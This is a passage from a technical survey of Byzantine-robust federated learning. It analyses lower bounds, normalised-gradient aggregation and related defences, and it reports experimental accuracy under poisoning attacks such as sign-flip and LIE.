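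### An attacker can look like an unusual honest client

When honest clients disagree at the optimum, a server cannot always tell an attacker from an honest client with unusual data. Suppose ten clients have losses (w − c_m)²/2, with c_m = 0 for six of them, 10 for two and −10 for two. The server knows that two clients are Byzantine. These two follow the training procedure exactly but use invented data.

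The honest average loss is smallest at 2.5 if the clients at −10 are Byzantine, and at −2.5 if the clients at 10 are. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to produce the same model. Any value of w is at least 2.5 away from one of these two minimisers, and the gradient of the corresponding honest loss at w has length at least 2.5. This holds for any aggregation rule, number of rounds or amount of computation.

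The general version has f clients at each extreme and M − 2f in the middle. Let G² be the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean. The squared gradient length in the worse case is then at least

G² · f / (M − 2f).

In the example, G² is 18.75 and the formula gives 6.25, the square of 2.5. (The construction is elementary.)

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, for any optimisation algorithm, some set of smooth and strongly convex losses leaves an expected squared gradient of at least the order of δG². They also exploited the ambiguity in an attack called mimic, in which every Byzantine client copies one honest client. With five attackers among 25 clients and MNIST images divided by digit, mimic reduced accuracy to 37% for Krum, 64% for the coordinate-wise median and 79% for the geometric median. All three stayed above 90% when clients had similar data. Plain averaging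 still reached 93% on the divided data, because copied uploads only give one honest client extra weight.

### When the tolerated share falls below one half

A single constant G cannot describe the disagreement in many ordinary problems. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give a least-squares example with one parameter w and two clients, whose gradients are w and 0. Their average squared distance from the mean gradient is w²/4, which has no upper limit. Allouah and colleagues therefore use the condition

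average squared distance ≤ G² + B²‖∇F‖².

G measures the disagreement that remains at a stationary point, and B measures how quickly disagreement can grow with the global gradient. The least-squares example satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B = 1.

Allouah and colleagues proved that a method can guarantee a bounded error only if

f/M < 1/(2 + B²).

The limit is one half for B = 0, one third for B = 1 and one sixth for B = 2. It follows from a version of the previous example in which most clients have no preference. Let f clients prefer 0 and f prefer a distant point z, with equally curved losses, while the other M − 2f have completely flat losses. Either group with a preference could be Byzantine, so the server cannot choose between 0 and z, however far apart they are. A fraction p = f/(M − f) of the honest clients has some gradient g and the rest have none. The average squared distance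 is p(1 − p)‖g‖² and the squared global gradient is p²‖g‖², so

B² = (1 − p)/p = (M − 2f)/f.

Solving for f/M gives 1/(2 + B²). Allouah and colleagues give the indifferent clients a slight curvature and assume that G is positive. The flat version shows that the limit applies even when G is zero. (This simplified derivation is elementary.)

In this example, the normalised mean has the best possible tolerance if zero uploads contribute nothing. The indifferent clients add nothing to the alignment R, so R = p and the tolerated share R/(1 + R) is exactly 1/(2 + B²). Whichever method the server uses, the honest clients with nonzero gradients have to outnumber the attackers.

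B can be large in principle. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that the condition holds with B² = 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any client's loss and μ measures the smallest curvature of the average loss. If L/μ is 100, then B² is 199 and the tolerated share of malicious clients is about 0.5%. This value of B² is a worst case, and real clients may disagree much less.

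In one of their experiments, ten honest workers each held images of a single MNIST digit, and one to nine attackers flipped the signs of their gradients. The server averaged each upload with its nearest neighbours, then applied one of four robust rules. All four failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. A limit of one quarter corresponds to B = √2, but the experiment does not measure B, because a better method might have tolerated more attackers.

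Below the limit, Allouah and colleagues prove that the squared gradient can be forced to be at least

(G²/4) · f / (M − (2 + B²)f).

When B = 0, this is one quarter of the value in the ten-client construction, so the ten-client construction gives a slightly stronger limit.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

These lower bounds on the error are proportional to G², and the directional bound implies that G is zero. With N equally weighted honest clients, the inequality derived from it limits the average length of their gradients to ‖∇F‖/c and the length of any one gradient to N‖∇F‖/c. The average squared length is therefore at most N‖∇F‖²/c². Subtracting ‖∇F‖² gives the average squared distance from the mean, so the condition of Allouah and colleagues holds with

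G = 0 and B² = N/c² − 1.

The link between the two assumptions is an elementary derivation. The lower bound on the error is then zero, as Theorem 3.9 requires. The ten-client example does not satisfy the directional bound, because honest clients that prefer 0 and 10 pull in opposite directions between those values. In effect, the theorem assumes that no honest clients have conflicting preferences, which removes the ambiguity that attackers exploit.

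### How the error changes as attackers disappear

The lower bounds of Karimireddy and colleagues and of Allouah and colleagues are on the squared gradient, whereas Fed-NGA's theorems bound the gradient's length. If the squared error is proportional to the Byzantine share, reducing that share by a factor of 100 reduces the squared error by the same factor, but the length by a factor of only 10. For a randomised method, a lower bound on the average square also gives little information about the average length. A gradient that has length 10 with probability 1% and is zero otherwise has an average square of 1 but an average length of only 0.1. The ten-client argument avoids this problem because the distances to the two possible answers always add up to at least 5, so their averages also add up to at least 5.

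The smallest possible error also depends on how we measure heterogeneity. The table applies the same construction to fifty equally weighted clients. (The calculations are elementary, and the formula in the first row holds for up to one third Byzantine clients.)

| Measure of honest gradients' distances from their mean | Lower limit on gradient length | 1 of 50 Byzantine | 10 of 50 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
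| Largest distance, θ | θf/(M − 2f) | 0.02 θ | 0.33 θ |
| Root mean square distance, G | G√(f/(M − 2f)) | 0.14 G | 0.58 G |
| Mean distance, D | D(M − f)/(2(M − 2f)) | 0.51 D | 0.67 D |

With the mean distance, even a single attacker leaves a substantial error, because a small average can hide one honest client with very unusual data, which an attacker can imitate. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) use this measure in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* to analyse methods in which the server combines clients' momentum robustly and then normalises the result. Their residual is 4aζ/(1 − 4aB), where a is the aggregation rule's error factor, ζ is the part of the mean distance that remains at a stationary point, and B now limits how the mean distance grows with the gradient. They note that a is at least one half in the worst case and does not shrink as the number of attackers falls, so the residual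 disappears only if ζ is zero.

With the root mean square distance, robust aggregation rules come close to the lower limit. Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with a rule of constant κ leaves an average squared gradient of at most κG²/(1 − κB²), plus a term that shrinks as the number of rounds grows. When B = 0 and κ takes its smallest possible value, f/(M − 2f), this bound equals the square of the lower limit in the table. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* proves that a version of Huber aggregation has κ = 2f/(M − 3f). When 20% of clients are malicious, this κ is 1, three times the smallest possible value, so with B = 0 the squared error is also about three times the optimum.

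Later lower bounds also depend on the quality of the aggregation rule, measured by κ. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) proved a limit of order √κ · G on the gradient length itself, and developed methods that reach it with nearly the fewest possible gradient computations. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) extended the squared version to κG²/(1 − κB²), which matches the upper bound. Their proof uses an aggregation rule that makes the largest error its κ allows in every round, so the limit applies to the worst rule with a given κ, and a particular rule may do better.

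Ruan and colleagues found the same kind of limit for sampling noise, with σ² in place of G², when workers send their latest minibatch gradients. Worker momentum removes the error from sampling noise but not the error from differences in the workers' data. In tests on MNIST with 17 honest workers, momentum brought several robust rules close to plain averaging when the workers had similar data and used single-example batches. It made almost no difference when their data differed greatly and the batches held 64 images, and the robust rules still did worse than plain averaging.

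The normalised mean behaves differently as the share of attackers approaches zero. The next table uses full gradients and the largest distance θ, which Fed-NGA's assumptions also use. Its last column repeats the gradient length below which the alignment inequality no longer guarantees progress.

| Byzantine share | Length that no method can guarantee to beat | Length where the normalised mean's guarantee ends |
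|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 θ |
| 10% | 0.13 θ | 1.01 θ |
| 20% | 0.33 θ | 1.03 θ |
| 30% | 0.75 θ | 1.11 θ |
| 40% | 1.00 θ | 1.34 θ |

When the attackers' share is 40%, the normalised mean's guarantee is within about a third of the best possible, at least for the shortest gradient reached during training. At 10%, it is eight times as large as the lower limit. Even without attackers, the normalised mean can stop at a gradient almost as long as θ, as in the example with 51 clients at 0 and 49 at 1. It therefore compares worst with other methods when attackers are rare, which is probably usually the case.

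Some other methods have the same weakness. In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, one earlier method for non-convex losses has an error bound proportional to √(1 + δ) times the heterogeneity, so the bound stays positive even when the Byzantine share δ is zero.

The server can only achieve the values in the middle column if it knows how many attackers to expect. Ruan and colleagues describe the bias of robust rules without attackers as a necessary consequence of their protection. For example, a rule that tolerates ten attackers among fifty clients has to return 0 if forty clients upload 0 and ten upload 1, because the ten could be Byzantine. If they are honest, the correct average is 0.2 and θ is 0.8, so the error is 0.25 θ. This is much smaller than the normalised mean's error, which can be almost θ.

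## Methods that reduce the bias and what they cost in protection

A method can reduce the normalised mean's bias by making honest clients' uploads more similar, by normalising only after aggregation, or by saving what normalisation removed and sending it in later rounds. Each approach also changes what a Byzantine client can do.

### Momentum on the client

With worker momentum, client m updates its running average v_m as follows and uploads it:

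v_m ← (1 − ν)v_m + νg_m,

where ν is the weight of the newest gradient. If the minibatch noise is independent from round to round, averaging eventually shortens it by a factor of √(ν/(2 − ν)). For ν = 0.1 the factor is 0.23, the same as for a batch 19 times larger, with no extra gradient computation. If the noise was ten times as long as the gradient, the Byzantine share that the normalised mean tolerates would rise from 9% to 29%. (This elementary calculation ignores the lag described next.)

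The running average also contains gradients computed on earlier models. In Malinovsky and colleagues' analysis, this lag adds an error of up to (1 − ν)Lη/ν, or 9Lη for ν = 0.1. Momentum therefore needs a shorter step, especially with normalised updates, which do not shrink by themselves.

The bias caused by differences between clients' data remains. If the model were held fixed, v_m would settle at client m's own full gradient rather than the global one. With the five clients that preferred 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, training would still settle at 2 instead of 4.

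Robust rules have the same limitation, as Ruan and colleagues show with two honest workers. In a simplified version of their construction, the workers' losses are w²/2 + w and w²/2 − w, so the average loss is smallest at w = 0 and each gradient is always 1 away from the average gradient. A rule with constant κ can return a value √κ above the average gradient in every round, in which case training ends at w = −√κ instead of 0. Momentum does not change this, because the two workers' momenta settle as far apart as their gradients.

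The normalised mean still limits each client's influence by the same amount, but clients have to store a vector as large as the model and take part repeatedly, since a phone that joins for only one round has no earlier gradients to average.

### Normalising after a robust rule

Server-side normalisation reverses the order of the two operations. The server first combines the uploads with a robust aggregation rule A and then scales the result:

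v = A(v_1, …, v_M), w ← w − ηv/‖v‖.

For the five clients at w = 2, the average gradient is −2. Dividing it by its length leaves the sign unchanged, so the model keeps moving towards the true minimum instead of stopping. But the server cannot use the plain average under attack, and the robust rule that replaces it has its own bias. With the coordinate-wise median, for example, training would again stop at w = 2.

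RANGE (Turan et al., 2021) was an early method of this kind, and it averages robustly twice before normalising. It is meant for machines that switch between honest and Byzantine behaviour, so averaging over each machine's recent gradients can remove the occasional bad ones.

Yang and colleagues introduced ByzSGDnm, which combines worker momentum, a robust aggregation rule and server-side normalisation, to reduce the accuracy loss that large batches cause. They proved that the average gradient length falls like 1/T^(1/4) over T rounds, the best possible order for noisy gradients under their assumptions. Attackers slow this convergence but do not prevent it. With eight workers, three of them Byzantine, and an aggregation constant of 1, the leading term of the bound is about 1.9 times as large as without attackers, so reaching the same value takes about 14 times as many rounds. The bound has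 no residual error term because the theorem assumes that all workers draw their data from the same distribution.

Byz-NSGDM, the method of Bolatov and colleagues, makes the same update but allows workers' data to differ. Their theorem uses two constants. The first, ζ, bounds the root mean square distance between the honest clients' full gradients and their average. The second describes the rule A, whose output must satisfy

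‖A(v_1, …, v_M) − v̄‖ ≤ κ₁ · (average distance of the honest uploads from v̄),

where v̄ is the average honest upload. They call this constant κ. The subscript here distinguishes it from the κ used so far, which relates squared distances.

After K rounds, the smallest expected gradient length reached is at most

4κ₁ζ + a term of order 1/K^(1/4).

The proof uses the inequality behind Fed-NGA's tighter residual, but applies it only once, to the aggregated vector. The expected progress per round is therefore at least η(‖∇F‖ − 2‖v − ∇F‖), minus a small term of order η². The theorem sets the weight of the newest gradient to about 1/√K, so momentum averages out the part of the error v − ∇F that comes from honest clients' noise. The remaining part comes from the aggregation rule itself and is at most κ₁ times the spread among honest clients.

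The noise terms in the theorem vanish slowly. With forty honest workers and κ₁ = 2.67, they add up to 2.3σ after 500 rounds and 1.1σ after 10,000.

### Why κ₁ stays above one half

Malinovsky and colleagues use an example to show why κ₁ cannot approach zero as attackers become rare. In a version with fifty clients, suppose 49 upload 0, one uploads 1, and the server has to tolerate one attacker.

1. If the client that sent 1 is Byzantine, the honest uploads are identical and their spread is zero. The rule must therefore return 0.
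2. If one of the other clients is Byzantine, the honest average is 1/49. The server received the same uploads, so it still returns 0 and makes an error of 1/49.
3. In the second case, the average distance of the honest uploads from their mean is 2 · (1/49) · (48/49), or about 0.04. The error is 0.51 times this distance.

For f attackers among M clients, the same argument gives the factor from the earlier limit for the mean distance:

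κ₁ ≥ (M − f) / (2(M − 2f)).

Adding more honest clients reduces the error and the average distance at the same rate, so their ratio stays near one half. The root mean square distance shrinks more slowly, because squaring gives the one distant upload more weight. In this example, the root mean square distance is 0.14, seven times the error. A constant based on squared distances can therefore approach zero as attackers become rare, while κ₁ cannot. If there are no attackers to tolerate, the server can use the plain mean, and κ₁ drops to zero.

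Malinovsky and colleagues also show that the geometric median achieves κ₁ = 2(M − f)/(M − 2f), four times the lower limit.

These formulas can be compared directly with the tighter residual for the normalised mean in Fed-NGA, 2C(σ + θ)/(2C − 1). If clients send full gradients with equal weights and the loss is averaged over honest clients only, the derivation needs just the average distance of the honest clients' gradients from the global gradient, so ζ can replace θ. The residual becomes 2Cζ/(2C − 1), which equals 4κ₁ζ at the smallest possible κ₁. The published theorem for Byz-NSGDM therefore improves on the normalised mean by removing sampling noise, but it does not reduce the guaranteed error from differences in data.

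Using squared distances gives a better guarantee when attackers are rare. A rule with the earlier constant κ returns a vector within √κ times the root mean square spread, so the same proof leaves a residual of 2√κ · ζ. Malinovsky and colleagues prove a bound of this type with a larger constant. The last column below uses the version of Huber aggregation for which κ = 2f/(M − 3f). (The table is an elementary calculation. It assumes that sampling noise has gone and that the server knows f.)

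| Byzantine clients among 50 | Normalised mean | Byz-NSGDM theorem, geometric median | Server-side normalisation, Huber, squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 ζ | 8.2 ζ | 0.4 ζ |
| 5 | 2.3 ζ | 9.0 ζ | 1.1 ζ |
| 10 | 2.7 ζ | 10.7 ζ | 2.0 ζ |
| 15 | 3.5 ζ | 14.0 ζ | 4.9 ζ |

Normalising last therefore has the clearest advantage when attackers are few. At a 30% share, the normalised mean has the smaller proven residual.

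Server-side normalisation limits each client's influence less than normalising each client's gradient does. Suppose a server takes the median of 51 one-parameter gradients, of which 25 are −0.001, 25 are 0.001 and one comes from an attacker. The attacker decides the sign of the median. Without normalisation, the model would move by at most 0.001η, but server-side normalisation increases the step to η. If the server instead averaged normalised client gradients, the same attacker could change the step by at most 0.04η. A few attackers can therefore control a full-length step near a stationary point. As the model moves away, the honest gradients grow and agree more, which limits the damage.

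### Other ways to measure a step's length

Byzantine-robust Muon extends server-side normalisation to other norms. Muon is a neural network optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix. In the robust version by Malinovsky and colleagues, clients upload momenta and the server combines them robustly into m. The server then takes the step that minimises the dot product with m, among all steps of size at most η in the chosen norm.

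With the Euclidean norm, this gives the step −ηm/‖m‖. With the largest absolute entry as the norm, it gives a sign update. Muon uses the largest singular value as the norm, which is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If m has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the step is −ηUVᵀ, which makes all non-zero singular values equal.

A small example, not taken from any paper, shows how this affects an attacker. Let the honest aggregate be a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1. Muon's direction then has diagonal entries 1 and 1. An attacker that can shift the aggregate's second entry by −0.2 changes Muon's entries to 1 and −1, so the model takes a full step the wrong way along the second direction. Under Euclidean normalisation, the same shift would change the second entry only from about 0.01 to −0.01. With Muon and step size η, the loss still initially falls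 by 9.9η, compared with 10.1η without the attack, but the attacker controls a much larger movement than under Euclidean normalisation in a direction where the honest signal is weak.

The convergence theorem requires 4aB < 1, where a is the error factor and B limits how fast the clients' disagreement grows with the gradient. For the geometric median in the matching norm, a is 8/3 when 20% of clients are Byzantine, so B must be below about 0.09. The theorem measures gradients by the sum of their singular values. Converting ordinary noise bounds to this measure can multiply them by the square root of the matrix's smaller dimension, which is about 23 for a 512 × 512 matrix.

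Malinovsky and colleagues also analyse weight decay, where the server multiplies the parameters by 1 − d before each step. They prove that the length of the parameter vector then never exceeds the larger of its initial value and η/d.

An elementary calculation with the same recursion shows that the attackers' accumulated push under the normalised mean is at most η(1 − C)/d. For η = 0.01, d = 0.001 and a 30% attacker share, this limit is 3. Without decay, the push could reach 30 over 10,000 rounds. Weight decay also pulls the weights towards zero in honest training, so strong decay shifts the point where training settles.

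### Sending corrections to a stored estimate

Error compensation keeps per-client normalisation but applies it to a difference. In α-NormEC, the method of Shulgin and colleagues, client m stores an estimate h_m of its own gradient and sends only a bounded correction:

d_m = (∇F_m(w) − h_m) / (a + ‖∇F_m(w) − h_m‖),

h_m ← h_m + βd_m.

Here a is the smoothing constant from smoothed normalisation, and β sets how far an estimate can move in one round. The server adds β times the average correction to its own vector h, so h stays equal to the average of the clients' estimates. The server then moves the model by −ηh/‖h‖.

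The bias disappears because each estimate can eventually reach its client's full gradient. Return to the two clients that prefer 3 and −3, whose normalised gradients cancel at w = 2. Hold the model there, where the gradients are −1 and 5, and let both estimates start at zero, with a = 0 and β = 0.5. After two rounds the estimates are −1 and 1, and their average is still zero. The first estimate is now correct and stops, while the second continues and reaches 5 after ten rounds. The average is then 2, the true gradient. (This example is elementary.)

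Shulgin and colleagues prove, for full gradients and no attackers, that the smallest gradient length reached in T rounds is at most

(F(w(0)) − F_min) / (ηT) + 2r + Lη/2,

where F_min is a lower bound on the loss and r is the largest distance between a client's initial estimate and its initial gradient. Their theorem does not limit how much the clients' data may differ. It does need good initial estimates. If every estimate starts at zero, r is at least as large as the initial global gradient, so the model already satisfies the bound before training. If r shrinks like 1/√T, suitable steps make the whole bound fall at that rate.

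Each client could upload its first gradient without normalising it, which would give good initial estimates. But a Byzantine client could then send a huge vector in the first round, and the average would be as vulnerable as the plain mean.

Starting from zero does not solve the problem either, because nothing stops an attacker from sending the same unit vector in every round. Its stored estimate grows by β each time and reaches length βT. Suppose the honest clients' average estimate has length ℓ. The attackers can reverse the direction of h once (1 − C)βT exceeds Cℓ, so the tolerated Byzantine share after T rounds is only

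ℓ / (ℓ + βT).

The table uses ℓ = 1 and β = 0.1, the value that worked best in the CIFAR10 tests of Shulgin and colleagues. (The formula and table are elementary calculations.)

| Rounds | Length of an attacker's estimate | Tolerated Byzantine share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 300 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Any attacker eventually wins, even though the server limits every message to length one. The share of malicious clients that the method can tolerate falls further as honest gradients shrink, and server-side normalisation then produces a full-length step in the attackers' direction. Excluding the attacker later repairs h only if the server has stored each client's contribution separately.

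The server could make old corrections fade by multiplying every estimate by 1 − ρ in each round. No estimate could then grow longer than β/ρ, which would limit attackers but also honest clients. With a = 0 and small β, the method would therefore behave roughly like fixed clipping at β/ρ, and the bias would return for clients with gradients longer than this.

The private version of α-NormEC involves a similar trade-off. It sets β to β₀/T to keep privacy noise from accumulating, which means no estimate can move more than β₀ over the whole run. This limit would also restrict attackers, but it may stop honest estimates from moving far enough to correct their initial error, so the term 2r remains in the guarantee.

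### Error correction with a robust rule

Some recent methods combine error correction with Byzantine guarantees. The server stores a separate estimate for each client and applies a robust rule to the estimates. An attacker can still make its own estimate arbitrarily large, but the rule limits the effect of any estimate that lies far from the others.

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method, Byz-Clip21-SGD2M. Each client clips the difference between its momentum and its stored estimate, adds privacy noise and uploads the result. The server adds a small multiple β̂ of each upload to that client's estimate, then aggregates the estimates robustly.

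Their guarantee allows any smooth loss and does not require bounded gradients. When the privacy noise approaches zero, the bound on the average squared gradient approaches a quantity of order

Δ₀(√(cδ) + (cδ)^(1/3)),

where δ is the Byzantine share, c is the aggregation rule's constant and Δ₀ depends on the initial loss, the clients' initial disagreement and the sampling noise. This bound stays positive even if all clients have identical data and compute exact gradients. It also improves slowly as attackers become rarer, since dividing δ by 100 divides the second term by only 4.6.

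Islamov and colleagues give a separate theorem for training without privacy noise. They turn clipping off, which reduces the method to worker momentum with a robust aggregation rule. The residual on the squared gradient norm is then of order cδζ², which matches the known lower bound. The design uses clipping for privacy and relies on the robust rule to protect against attackers.

Other methods correct the error introduced by compression rather than the error introduced by clipping. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024) has each client compress the difference between its momentum and a stored estimate of that momentum, for example by keeping only the largest entries, and send the result. The server updates the estimates and aggregates them robustly. The paper suggests that compression also helps exclude attackers that send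 dense vectors. This only excludes careless attackers, because a competent one can send a few very large entries.

The Byz-DM21 method from *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) averages the momentum a second time, which roughly halves the remaining noise variance when the weight of new gradients is small. It leaves a residual of order κζ² on the squared gradient. In the paper's comparison, an earlier method for full gradients, Byz-EF21, left at least (κ + √κ)ζ². For κ = 0.02, the new residual is about eight times smaller, ignoring constants.

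A second version computes each minibatch's gradient at both the current and the previous model to correct the momentum's lag. Halving the gradient then takes about 8 times as many rounds instead of 16, but each client must compute two gradients per round.

None of these methods relies on scaling gradients to unit length as its defence. They also need more memory to store an estimate for each client. For fifty clients and the CIFAR10 network of 800,000 parameters, these estimates take about 160 MB. For a million phones they would take 3.2 TB, and most would be out of date by the time the phones took part again.

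### One shared estimate

Centred clipping also limits the difference between an upload and an estimate, but it uses one estimate v for all clients:

v ← v + Σ α_m clip_c(g_m − v),

where clip_c is fixed clipping at length c. The server usually starts from the previous round's aggregate.

Sharing the estimate prevents the unlimited drift that affects α-NormEC. Suppose the honest clients agree on a fixed gradient, and the attackers have pushed v a distance x away from it. The attackers can push by another (1 − C)c in the next step, but as long as x is below c the honest clients pull back by Cx. The two balance at

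x = (1 − C)c / C,

which is 0.25c at a 20% share, however long the attack lasts. In α-NormEC, no honest client pulls on an attacker's estimate. (This comparison is an elementary calculation.)

A shared estimate cannot match several different gradients, so bias between clients remains. When training stops, v is zero and the method acts like fixed clipping, so training with the five clients still stops at 2.75 when c = 5. A larger c removes this bias but gives each attacker more influence.

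Malinovsky and colleagues do not count centred clipping among the rules that satisfy their definition, because its threshold c depends on the spread of the honest gradients, which is unknown. If c is too small, the centre v also lags behind the honest gradient. With 20% attackers, v is guaranteed to catch up by only 0.6c per step while the honest gradients are more than c away from it.

### Letting the uploads set the threshold

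Allouah and colleagues' adaptive robust clipping, or ARC, needs an upper limit f on the number of attackers instead of a fixed length. The server ranks the uploads by length and shortens the longest

k = ⌊2f(M − f)/M⌋

of them to the length of the next one, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. It then applies a robust rule. With fifty clients and f = 10, it shortens the 16 longest uploads to the length of the seventeenth.

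The attackers cannot raise this threshold far. If all ten send huge vectors, the other six shortened uploads are honest, and the threshold is the length of the seventh-longest honest upload. The threshold also falls as honest gradients shrink, so attackers cannot gain relative strength late in training as they can when the clipping threshold is fixed.

ARC keeps the formal guarantee that fixed clipping loses. It shortens at most 16 of the 40 honest uploads. Allouah and colleagues' result on clipping implies that this raises κ by at most 16/24, or about 0.67. The general bound on the increase is 2f/(M − 2f), which goes to zero as f does.

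ARC does not remove the bias against clients with long gradients. For the five clients with f = 1, the server shortens the longest gradient to the length of the second longest. If it then takes the plain average, training stops at 2 (by elementary calculation), the same point as under the normalised mean. ARC mainly protects a robust rule from long uploads, and that rule must still handle the disagreement among honest clients.

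### Mixing uploads before aggregation

Bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed for clients with different data, reduces the disagreement between uploads before the server applies the robust rule. In each round the server shuffles the uploads, divides them into buckets of s clients, averages each bucket and applies the rule to the averages. Opposing differences between uploads partly cancel within a bucket, which reduces the variance by about a factor of s.

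One Byzantine client can determine its bucket's average by sending a vector with a large norm. The server must therefore keep the bucket size s small enough that most buckets contain no attacker.

Bucketing could also precede normalisation. Suppose many honest clients have losses (w − c_m)²/2 and their preferred values c_m follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The server normalises the bucket averages, and attackers always push downwards with huge vectors. (The table gives elementary numerical solutions for the resting point. The true minimiser is 1.)

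| Clients per bucket | No attackers | 5% Byzantine | 10% Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

Buckets of five almost remove the bias when all clients are honest. But with 10% attackers, 41% of these buckets contain at least one attacker, and the result is worse than without bucketing. Buckets of two improve the result in all three cases. If one bucket held all the clients, the server would be normalising the plain mean, and a single attacker could choose the mean's direction.

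Nearest-neighbour mixing chooses the groups by distance instead of at random. The server replaces each upload with the average of its M − f nearest uploads, counting itself, and then applies a robust rule. With fifty clients and f = 10, each average contains forty uploads, at least thirty of them honest, so even a distant malicious upload is replaced by a mostly honest average. Allouah and colleagues proved in 2023 that mixing reduces κ for the standard rules to the order of f/M, the best order possible.

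Mixing can remove the influence of an honest client with unusual data. In the simple five-client example with f = 1, mixing replaces the preferred values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with 1.5, and replaces 14 with 5. A median or normalised mean of the mixtures would then stop training at 1.5. This is the average of the four similar clients, but it is further from the true minimum of 4 than the 2 reached by the normalised mean without mixing. Mixing also requires the distance between every pair of uploads, which takes O(pM²) work, the same as Krum.

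### Protection and cost compared

In the table, "the rule's limit" means the error that the chosen robust aggregation rule allows, and "influence" means the greatest effect that changing one client's upload can have.

| Method | Bias removed | Influence in one round | Influence over many rounds | Knowledge needed | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mean | None | 2α_m of a step | Adds up, by at most 2α_m of a step per round | None | None |
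| Normalised mean with worker momentum | Most sampling noise | 2α_m of a step | As above | Momentum weight | Client memory, repeated participation |
| Server-side normalisation after a robust rule | Bias from normalising each client | Up to the whole direction when the honest average is short | Honest gradients pull back as they grow | Depends on the rule | The robust rule |
| α-NormEC | All normalisation bias, given good initial estimates | 2βα_m in the average estimate | Unlimited | β and initial estimates | Client memory, repeated participation |
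| Robust rule on stored estimates | Error from clipping or compression, partly or fully | The rule's limit | The rule's limit | Depends on the rule | One stored vector per client on the server |
| Centred clipping | Bias from differences shorter than c | 2cα_m per clipping step | Honest clients pull the shared estimate back | Spread of honest uploads | Several passes over the uploads |
| ARC with a robust rule | Loss of the formal guarantee under fixed clipping | The rule's limit, after shortening | As in one round | f | Sorting the lengths |
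| Bucketing | Part of the noise and of the client bias | A whole bucket, then the rule's limit | New random buckets each round | Upper limit on the Byzantine share | Very little |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | Much of the robust rule's own error | The rule's limit, after dilution | As in one round | f | O(pM²) distances |

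## What the experiments show

Unlike a guarantee, which covers the worst attacker, an experiment measures what one attack does to one network. In the published tests, normalising every upload stops attacks that depend on long vectors, but attackers who push in one fixed direction every round still do serious damage. Fed-NGA outperforms other methods even when nobody attacks, so not all of its lead under attack comes from better protection.

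### How the Fed-NGA tests worked

For the NeurIPS version, Zuo and colleagues simulated fifty clients. They trained a small convolutional network (LeNet) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) for 500 rounds on MNIST and CIFAR10. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, they trained the larger MobileNetV3 for 100 rounds. Byzantine clients held between 10% and 40% of the weight. They compared their method with plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, Krum, the geometric median, centred clipping and maximum correntropy aggregation (MCA), which gives distant uploads less weight.

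The clients held different mixes of classes, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution whose concentration parameter β ranged from 0.6 down to 0.2. Smaller values make the mixes more uneven. By a simple calculation, with ten classes, two random images from the same client belong to the same class about 23% of the time at β = 0.6 and 40% at β = 0.2, compared with 10% for evenly mixed data. Even the β = 0.2 setting is less uneven than giving each client images of only one digit.

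Normalisation changes what is left of each of the five attacks:

| Attack | Upload of each Byzantine client | What remains after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Random numbers with variance 90 | A random direction |
| Same-value | The number 1 in every coordinate | The same direction every round |
| Sign-flip | −3 times the sum of the honest gradients | The reverse of the honest sum |
| LIE ("a little is enough") | The honest average, shifted by a multiple of each coordinate's standard deviation | A direction near the honest average, if the shift is small |
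| FoE ("fall of empires"), an inner-product attack | A negative multiple of the honest average | The reverse of the honest sum |

The vectors sent in the sign-flip and FoE attacks differ only in length, which Fed-NGA normalises away, so the two are the same attack on Fed-NGA. The TinyImageNet results at β = 0.6 confirm this, with Fed-NGA's accuracies under the two attacks differing by at most about half a percentage point. The five attacks are therefore only four distinct tests of Fed-NGA, though they are still five tests of the other rules.

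### Accuracy under attack

On CIFAR10 with LeNet, Fed-NGA reached 54.5% accuracy without an attack. When attackers held 30% of the weight, its accuracy was about 51% to 52% under four of the attacks but only 29.2% under the same-value attack.

The direction and weight of the malicious uploads explain the four milder results. The Gaussian attack's random vectors are almost perpendicular to the gradient, so their main effect is to shorten the useful part of the step. A LIE upload with a small shift still points in roughly the right direction. Sign-flip and FoE uploads point directly against the honest ones, but they carry only 30% of the weight, which is too little to reverse the step when the honest clients mostly agree.

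TinyImageNet was much harder. Each cell in the next table gives Fed-NGA's accuracy and then the best other method's, for β = 0.6. Without an attack, Fed-NGA scored 57.0% and the best other method 55.7%.

| Attack | 10% Byzantine | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 56.5 / 54.6 | 55.8 / 54.2 | 54.8 / 53.8 | 53.1 / 53.7 |
| LIE | 56.3 / 54.7 | 55.8 / 54.3 | 55.0 / 53.7 | 53.9 / 53.7 |
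| Same-value | 55.4 / 54.9 | 49.3 / 49.0 | 22.7 / 46.0 | 2.2 / 50.4 |
| Sign-flip | 52.7 / 54.5 | 45.4 / 43.1 | 13.4 / 36.7 | 0.5 / 31.6 |
| FoE | 52.2 / 54.5 | 45.2 / 42.9 | 12.9 / 22.6 | 0.0 / 3.2 |

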